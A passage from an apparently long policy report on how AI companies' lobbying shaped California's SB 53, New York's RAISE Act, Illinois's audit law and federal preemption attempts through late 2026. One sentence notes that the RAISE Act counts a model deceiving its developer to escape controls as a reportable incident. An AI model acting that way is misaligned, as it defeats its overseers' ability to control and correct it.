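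Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 for fear of losing AI companies even if nobody had lobbied him, and his public reasons don't settle the question because he would probably have given the same ones if lobbyists had persuaded him. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes an intense industry campaign against the bill, but there is no good evidence on how much it affected the veto. If Newsom was weighing jobs and tax revenue, the industry's presence in the state may have influenced him more than its lobbying did.

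### The working group and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced a group of experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails", as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her start-up, World Labs. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also favoured independent evaluation of models, but did not endorse any particular bill.

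Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, at first a narrow bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute. After the report, he added disclosure requirements for developers. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models pass thresholds for training cost and computing | For the main duties, those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million |
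| Safety plan | Publish with redactions, and follow | Publish with redactions, and follow |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Enforcement | Attorney General may sue over harm or imminent risk | Attorney General may seek fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |
| Built-in shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
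| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Customer checks for computing clusters | Required | Not required |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors' workers | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| CalCompute | Included | Included |

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) emphasised that companies and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and that a state department must recommend updates to the law each year. A developer does not break the law merely by having a poor safety plan, as long as it publishes the plan and follows it honestly. Under SB 1047, the quality of the plan would have mattered in court if something went wrong.

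Anthropic was the only major AI company that publicly supported SB 53, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). It announced its support in September, when legislators had nearly finished the text. OpenAI argued for national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) describes the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with companies including OpenAI and Meta. After Newsom signed the bill, an OpenAI spokesperson said that, if the state implemented it correctly, the law would be a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). New York has since borrowed much of SB 53's text.

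### Did the companies weaken the law, or did the veto?

Much of SB 53, the 2025 law, matches what Anthropic had sought in its July 2024 letter. In August 2024, the company told Newsom that legislators had not addressed its concerns about customer checks, short deadlines for incident reports, and broad whistleblower protections. SB 53 accommodates all three concerns and uses the 15-day reporting deadline that Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic had also wanted developers to publish safety plans without the state dictating their content, and wanted enforcement before any harm to be limited largely to ensuring that companies were honest about those plans. SB 53 broadly takes this approach.

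The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The EU's AI Act also sets 15 days as the normal deadline for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems, so the deadline was not unique to Anthropic. The Chamber of Commerce had also attacked the customer checks, and any sponsor trying again after a veto would probably have dropped them. More importantly, Anthropic had called shared liability for catastrophes the core of its 2024 proposal, but SB 53 has no such provision, so on that point it requires less of developers than Anthropic had been willing to accept.

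The working group's report explains much of SB 53's contents. It recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener expanded the bill after it was published. The report does not explain why SB 53 lacks an audit requirement, since the experts had favoured independent evaluation. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in early September 2025, days before Anthropic endorsed the bill. Someone other than the experts must have wanted the audits removed. Anthropic is not an obvious candidate, since in 2024 it had named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable. Andreessen Horowitz had objected to audits that year, but so had others who feared the cost.

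In 2024 industry opponents attacked SB 1047's provisions on audits, built-in shutdown and liability, and Wiener kept all three in some form. SB 53, the 2025 law, had none of them. The industry's demands had not changed much, so they alone cannot explain why he gave way the second time. The most likely reason is the veto of SB 1047, which showed that he needed Newsom's agreement and that passing a bill over the industry's objections might achieve nothing.

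By 2025, the Trump administration and leading Republicans in Congress wanted a pause on state AI laws, which gave Californian legislators a reason to write a modest bill. Meta announced a super PAC for California elections in August 2025, while the bill was still pending, and Wiener has since run for Congress. The threat of Meta's spending could have influenced the final amendments somewhat, but there is no sign that any legislator changed position because of the announcement.

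The company letters therefore explain some of SB 1047's wording quite well, while the veto and the expert report better explain what SB 53 contains. These explanations overlap, because the veto may have been partly a result of lobbying. If so, the industry gained far more by opposing the bill outright than by asking for amendments. Anthropic's detailed letter softened a bill that never became law, while the companies that opposed SB 1047 to the end got SB 53, which has no liability, shutdown or audit provisions.

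### Audits return in 2026

A year later Newsom signed two bills on independent evaluation, which SB 53 had left out. According to CIO Dive, SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The framework demands less of developers than SB 1047, which would have required them to hire an auditor every year, but a later law could require developers to use it.

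OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly backed both bills. It is not clear whether they did so before or after legislators settled the final wording. Early support could have helped shape the text or get it through the legislature, as Anthropic's conditional support did in August 2024. Support for a finished bill would show only that the companies found it acceptable.

Industry attitudes had begun to shift before the bills passed. While SB 813 was pending, the California State Assembly noted in an analysis of the bill that companies, federal policymakers and other states increasingly supported requiring independent evaluation. The version it examined would have created a state commission to write the standards that auditors apply. A developer that expects audits anyway has an obvious reason to want a single set of standards and a chance to comment on them.

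## State safety laws in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill required more of developers than California's law did, but most of the difference was gone from the final version in March 2026. Illinois then enacted a law in July 2026 that requires annual outside audits, which legislators in California and New York had dropped a year earlier. Many of the same companies lobbied in all three states, so something other than the industry's size or wealth must explain the different results.

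### What changed before the legislature voted

Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member with a master's degree in computer science, wrote the RAISE Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes. In an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025), Bores said he sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024 and a second in December, and got marked-up edits back each time. He published the bill in March 2025, received more edits, and amended it in May and June.

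The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it in March, would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and would have protected employees who reported a risk of catastrophe. It would also have set fines of up to 5 per cent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models (the most capable ones), or 15 per cent for a repeat violation. The Senate's next printed version replaced these percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. Since 5 per cent of $200 million is $10 million, the change raised the maximum for developers that had spent less than $200 million and lowered it for those that had spent more, with the largest reductions for the biggest spenders.

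The June amendments removed the audits and the employee protections. They also narrowed a developer's responsibility for harm caused by someone else, such as a person who uses a model to build a weapon. Under the earlier text, such harm counted if the developer had made it substantially easier or more likely. Under the new text, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or safeguards could have prevented it.

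The audits were cut from the bill at the very end. In *Frontier Model Safety*, a talk he gave less than two weeks before the vote, Bores still listed them among the bill's four main duties. He also said that no individual company had opposed the bill publicly, but many big ones were pushing back in private. He later explained that the industry had refused to accept audits, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*.

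This is fairly good evidence of influence, because Bores, the sponsor, said why the text changed. It is weaker than the evidence from SB 1047, because he did not name the companies and their edits are not public. By then he was also running for Congress, and a super PAC funded by AI investors opposed him, so he had reason to stress the industry's resistance and his own willingness to compromise.

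The bill that the New York State Senate printed in June, and that both chambers passed, contained no audit requirement, so the governor did not remove one. Some later accounts misdate the removal. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), for example, says that New York initially passed an audit requirement, which was then removed during months of negotiation.

### The campaign for a veto

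The bill passed on 12 June by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Within days, two technology trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, called for Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, as Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported. Jack Clark of Anthropic objected more mildly that some of the definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill posed a risk to smaller companies. By August, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a lobbying effort for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025).

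The best figures concern the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and venture capital firms that includes Andreessen Horowitz. City & State (2025) reported that it was sending legislators a memo against the bill before they voted. In October, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* used state filings and advertising records to trace its spending:

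| Spending by the American Innovators Network | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with lobbying firms | More than $250,000 | 2025, up to early October |
| Google advertisements against the RAISE Act | Almost $60,000 | From late June |
| Facebook advertisements on AI bills in New York | $57,000 to almost $70,000 | June to early August |

The lobbying contracts covered work across the state, so not all of that money went towards fighting the RAISE Act. The advertising fits a campaign aimed at the governor. The Google ads began after the legislature had voted, and some Facebook ads gave viewers a form letter to send to her office.

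Developers lobbied too, but their spending on this bill is harder to isolate. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Anthropic first registered to lobby in the state in July 2025, a month after the bill passed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Its registered lobbying therefore cannot explain the changes legislators made in May and June, although the company may have sent Bores comments without registering.

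### The governor's rewrite

A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the usual procedure, known as chapter amendments. The governor agrees on changes with legislative leaders and the sponsor, then signs the original bill, and the legislature passes a second bill that makes the changes.

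In December Hochul's office sent legislators a version that replaced the entire text of the RAISE Act with that of SB 53, with few changes. Three outlets reported this separately, in Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Lapowsky and Axios relied on unnamed people who had read the document, but the final law supports their account because it follows SB 53's structure and uses the same thresholds.

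| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Governor's proposal, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such training | Those with a frontier model and yearly revenue above $500 million | Same as the proposal |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
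| Safety plan | Describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Describe the developer's general approach | Describe in detail how the developer handles each risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or less if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
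| Outside audits | None | None | None |

The switch from computing costs to revenue exempts some developers from the main duties. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which is thought to train large models but has no revenue. The final law also omits a provision in the June bill that covered some cheaper models made by "knowledge distillation", which means training a small model on a larger one's output. Lapowsky reports that the bill's drafters had the Chinese developer DeepSeek in mind.

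Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, after legislators had won some concessions. Besides the 72-hour deadline and the higher fine for repeat violations, they got a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. It probably was at the time, but the sponsors had good reason to present a compromise as a victory.

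The 72-hour deadline is a smaller gain than it looks because the definition of an incident also changed. Under the June bill, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In the final text, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, theft counts only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape controls counts even without harm, if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

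Developers also gained time. The June bill would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after it became law. Under the amending bill, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, the law instead takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

### Who asked for California's text

The investors and most of the trade groups had asked for a veto, so the rewrite was not their first choice. Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology industry, made the clearest request for something like it. Dayen notes in the *American Prospect* that one of the group's representatives had told the *New York Times* it wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law. But Lapowsky's sources said that in talks with legislators, Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language, and that Hochul's proposal went further than the group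 had sought. Both accounts could be true if Tech:NYC wanted the two laws to be similar but not identical.

None of these reports identifies a developer that asked Hochul to replace the bill's whole text with SB 53's. The change suited OpenAI, which had welcomed SB 53 as a step towards harmonised rules, but that does not show that OpenAI proposed it. The decision seems to have come from the governor's office.

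Hochul also had her own reasons. According to Bloomberg Law, she had blocked earlier attempts to restrict AI. President Trump was promising an executive order against state AI laws. Opponents of those laws complained mainly about a patchwork of conflicting rules, and copying California addressed that complaint.

Both sides raised money for Hochul's campaign. Lapowsky reports that a fundraiser held by Bores brought in $250,000. Dayen reports that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had opposed the bill for months, also held fundraisers. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have "no impact on government decisions". Neither report gives the opponents' total, so it is unclear which side raised more. Bores's side lost the ban on dangerous models and the original threshold despite his fundraiser.

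The threat of super PAC spending may also have deterred Hochul. In mid-November the super PAC Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. In December its affiliate Think Big spent $118,350 opposing him, shortly before news of the rewrite broke, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. One person who had read the governor's edits told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." That is a guess, and Hochul's earlier caution about regulating AI is enough to explain her position. The final law satisfied the super PAC, and one of its leaders later cited the group's support for the RAISE Act in a CNBC interview.

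### When a governor has the last word

Kroszner and Stratmann theorize that an industry concentrates its contributions on the committee that controls its bills. But committees had little effect on the RAISE Act. The Assembly's Science and Technology Committee approved it unanimously while it still required audits. The sponsors removed that requirement soon afterwards, and the governor obtained the remaining large changes six months later.

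The banking section's example can show why donors might neglect committees in such a system. A legislator's help cost 40 and was worth 80 to the group. Now let *s* be the chance that the governor leaves the legislator's change in place. If the group must pay before it knows, the help is worth only *s* × 80, and the condition for a trade becomes

*d* ≥ *c* / (*s* × *b*).

If the governor undoes half of such changes, a trade would require *d* to be 1, which is impossible for anyone who might lose office. Even an established legislator with a *d* of 0.855 can trade only if the change has at least a 58 per cent chance of surviving. Donors can therefore be expected to turn to the governor, just as donors in other states gave more to leaders who gained control of committee assignments. The fundraisers for Hochul fit the broader prediction that money goes to whoever controls the text.

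A lasting exchange with a governor is nevertheless hard to sustain. She deals with every industry in the state, so she can easily replace one donor with another and is harder to hold to a bargain. She also has less need of a clear reputation on any one subject. Staying vague did not seem to help members of the House Banking Committee raise money, but it may help a governor, because both sides depend on whether she signs a bill and neither can turn to anyone else. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had let the bill sit on her desk for months to raise money from both sides. She had an incentive to do so, but their suspicion is the only evidence that this was her motive.

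Hochul had the last word, but legislators had to pass the second bill, so they could refuse her terms and dare her to veto the first. A sponsor will normally accept almost anything better than a veto. But SB 53 already bound the large developers, and one of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between a copy of it and no law at all. Because Hochul was offering so little, legislators had little to lose by holding out. She also wanted a law to sign, and when she had one she announced that New York was "setting the national standard". These two pressures probably explain why she conceded on deadlines and fines but kept the revenue threshold and left out the ban.

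### Illinois requires audits

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require annual independent audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

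Most of the Illinois law resembles New York's. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, requires them to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, and sets the same maximum fines. Its audit requirement closely resembles the one that Bores and Gounardes gave up in June 2025. Both requirements call for an outside auditor to check each year whether the developer has complied.

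Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped to shape SB 315, points out that a developer could follow its own framework, pass the audit, and still release something dangerous (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). In that respect the bill is weaker than the RAISE Act of June 2025, which had no audits but banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

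Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315 before it passed, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. OpenAI preferred federal rules, but Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team told a state Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel" if their laws were aligned. The positions of Google, Meta and xAI are less clear.

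The main recorded objection came from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives. Its representative told a committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The audits stayed in the bill. TechNet's objection had practical merit because auditors have few settled methods for this kind of audit, though the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop some. Press coverage of SB 315 does not link any change in the bill's wording to a company's request, so it provides no evidence comparable to Anthropic's letter on SB 1047.

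Press reports in spring 2026 also said that OpenAI had backed a separate Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability if their models caused catastrophic harm. It is unclear how far that bill got. Supporting it would have been consistent with supporting SB 315. A developer might readily accept audits but work hard to avoid liability, because an audit is a predictable expense and a lawsuit after a catastrophe could bankrupt the company. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce SB 315, so it gives the public no new right to sue.

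### Why record spending did not stop it

The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, even though the industry was spending more on politics than ever before. Lobbying firms in Washington earned $37.2 million from AI-related work in the last quarter of 2025, 38 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government. Americans for Financial Reform's *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* calculates that AI and cryptocurrency PACs together had spent over $10 million in Illinois.

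Little of this money was aimed at the people deciding on SB 315. The lobbying total covers only lobbying in Washington. The AI super PAC ads in Illinois that Americans for Financial Reform describes praised two former members of Congress, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, for their votes on health care. State legislators had no particular reason to see such ads as a threat.

The companies' own positions probably mattered more than where the money went. Bores dropped audits in New York because, by his account, the industry would not accept them. A year later two of the leading developers supported a bill that required audits, so TechNet had to argue that audits were unworkable while companies that would undergo them disagreed. Under the simple model, those developers stood to gain little from weakening the bill. They were already subject to similar laws in two larger states, the audits would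 test them against frameworks they had written, and a first fine could not exceed 0.2 per cent of the revenue of even the smallest company covered. A legislator who fought the bill on their behalf would have been alone, or nearly so, in voting against a popular measure.

Pritzker was the other possible obstacle. Like New York's governor, he could have sought a weaker bill after it passed, because the Illinois constitution lets a governor return a bill with recommended changes. But WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported that he said he would sign it. That left opponents with almost nobody to persuade, whereas opponents in New York had six months to lobby an undecided governor.

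## The attempt to override state AI laws from Washington

As states passed their own AI laws, much of the industry asked Washington for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Between spring 2025 and December 2026, supporters pursued it through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order and several separate AI bills. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress throughout, and their leaders mostly favoured the idea, but Congress has not overridden any state AI law.

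### Why one federal rule is worth more than winning in each state

A developer normally trains one model for the whole country. If one large state requires it to test the model before release, it has to run the tests even if no other state asks for them, so losing in that state can cancel out the industry's wins elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that strict bills come up in ten states and the industry has a 95 per cent chance of defeating each. If the results are independent, its chance of defeating all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If legislators bring the bills back the next year, its chance of defeating all of them in both years is about 36 per cent. A federal law overriding state AI laws would block such bills in every state for as long as Congress left it in place.

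The results in different states are not really independent, because an industry victory in one can spread to others. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 led to a weaker California law, which New York then largely copied. The argument is also weaker for rules on how people use AI, because a company can sometimes change its product for one state.

Companies with different views on safety can want preemption. Some want no rules. Others accept a law like SB 53 but want to stop states from going further, and they would lose little if Congress copied SB 53 and overrode any stricter state law.

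The companies mostly talk about conflicting rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association: "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective." He wanted a consistent national standard. He pointed out that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He also argued that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most.

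According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. That is a lot for a company selling AI products nationwide to track, but this burden is a weaker argument for preempting laws on catastrophic risk, since only three states have them and New York and Illinois followed California's closely.

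### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax-and-spending bill with a clause that would bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The clause, drafted in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put no federal safety rules in their place. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) describes the ban as a top priority for Meta and for venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz. A Microsoft vice president also publicly argued for the ban.

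Most companies left the lobbying to trade associations such as the Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, whose head, Chip Pickering, is a former congressman. INCOMPAS represents Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. AppleInsider, citing a *Financial Times* report, says that none of the four would comment on its lobbying. Using a trade association can let a young industry benefit from an older group's standing with legislators, though the companies may only have wanted to keep their names out of an unpopular fight. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, citing the same report, says that the effort divided both the AI industry and the Republican party.

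Supporters put the ban in the tax bill because that bill could pass the Senate by a simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation, while most bills need 60 votes out of 100. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about policy out of reconciliation bills, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband grants. States that wanted a share of the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The official who rules on Senate procedure accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

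The rewrite gave states a second reason to object. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that Cruz's first text concerned $500 million of new broadband money. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, claimed that a later draft put the whole $42 billion programme at risk. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she lists as opponents 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Some Republican senators were also defending their own states' laws. Marsha Blackburn, for example, represents Tennessee, which protects musicians from unauthorised AI imitations.

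Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell that removed the clause. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the vote a loss for the Silicon Valley leaders and White House officials who had pushed the measure.

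The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the clause. Once the deal had collapsed, its supporters had nothing to gain by defending it. Before then, the party could lose only three Republican senators on the whole tax bill, and Bloomberg Government had found at least four with reservations about the ban on state AI laws. Keeping the ban could have defeated the bill, Trump's most important law of the year, which passed without it by 51 votes to 50.

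Publicity also mattered. According to MeriTalk, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not noticed the clause when she voted for the House bill, and she threatened to vote against the final version because of it. By late June, governors and attorneys general were also campaigning against the clause.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep trying to override state AI laws. *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing both the White House and Congress by August 2025. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new language in November. House leaders considered putting it in the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress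 passes that bill every year, so it attracts clauses that would struggle to pass on their own.

The armed services committees write the annual defense bill, which needs Democratic votes to pass the Senate. Party leaders left preemption out of the final version in December. The objections from July remained, and supporters needed more votes than they had then because the defense bill was not moving through reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate.

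On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies mainly on lawsuits and funding restrictions. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it requires the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cuts off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" laws. The funding restriction revives much of the grant condition that the Senate had rejected in July, in an order that no committee handled and no legislator voted on.

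Lobbyists had access to the White House in the days before the order. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reports that Bruce Mehlman, whose clients include Andreessen Horowitz, attended a televised meeting there with Trump and technology executives on 10 December. The meeting probably did not produce the order, since it covered AI chip exports among other things and the administration's advisers had favoured preemption since at least June.

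States continued to enact laws on catastrophic risk after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law the following July. Colorado, however, retreated from its 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has opposed every federal attempt at preemption, complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had already expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

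### The bills of 2026

In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Within a week, lobbyists said they would turn from the White House to Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026).

The main House proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft of 4 June would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models, but kept state rules on how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

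A single bill on that scale would have gone to as many as eight committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. The House Science Committee approved its part in July. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the bill went to Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee.

That bill applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as SB 53. They would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. In return, states could not impose new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities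 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would therefore require more of developers than SB 53 does. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the bill.

In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a different draft. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), citing a Senate aide and lobbyists, reports that the draft would have required developers to show on request that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would have let government auditors test their products. It would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

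Cantwell, whose committee would have handled the bill, did not take part in these talks. She opposed preempting state laws with a weak federal standard and wanted independent testing, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Cruz and Klobuchar had not reached an agreement by late September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that his committee could not take up a bill until after the November election.

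### OpenAI's call for federal rules and the White House accord

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The company had long preferred federal law to state law, but it was asking for binding rules at a time when the President and the Speaker of the House wanted none. Five days later Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and called the alarm about AI a "hoax". Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate."

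On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

The accord is another exchange without an enforceable contract. Its signatories have a reason to comply only while they value their standing with the administration or the public. The accord does not change state law, so Illinois can still require audits of the same developers starting in 2028. But it gave Republicans who opposed legislation an alternative to point to on the day news broke of the stalled Senate talks.

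### After the election

Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities from January 2027 at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The outgoing Congress still had a few weeks to legislate, and Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Trahan instead began rewriting the bill for the new majority, and may go ahead without him. Cruz, too, was talking about finding common ground in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The AI measures most likely to pass in December were limits on chip exports, which House leaders of both parties wanted to add to the defence bill.

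Trahan's outline, published on 19 November, proposes a federal floor that would override only weaker state laws, so states could keep or pass stricter ones. The main proposals since 2025 would override less and less state law.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | AI laws with more exemptions, for five years | None |
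| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | Published safety plans, among others |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Safety plans, incident reports, independent review |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Laws on certain risks from AI models | Reasonable precautions, government testing |
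| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the federal one | As in the FRONTIER Act, with wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors |

A floor would give developers little of what made preemption attractive, because the strictest large state could still set the rule for the whole country. It would also be hard to enact. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. Even with every Democrat in favor, a bill would need four Republican votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

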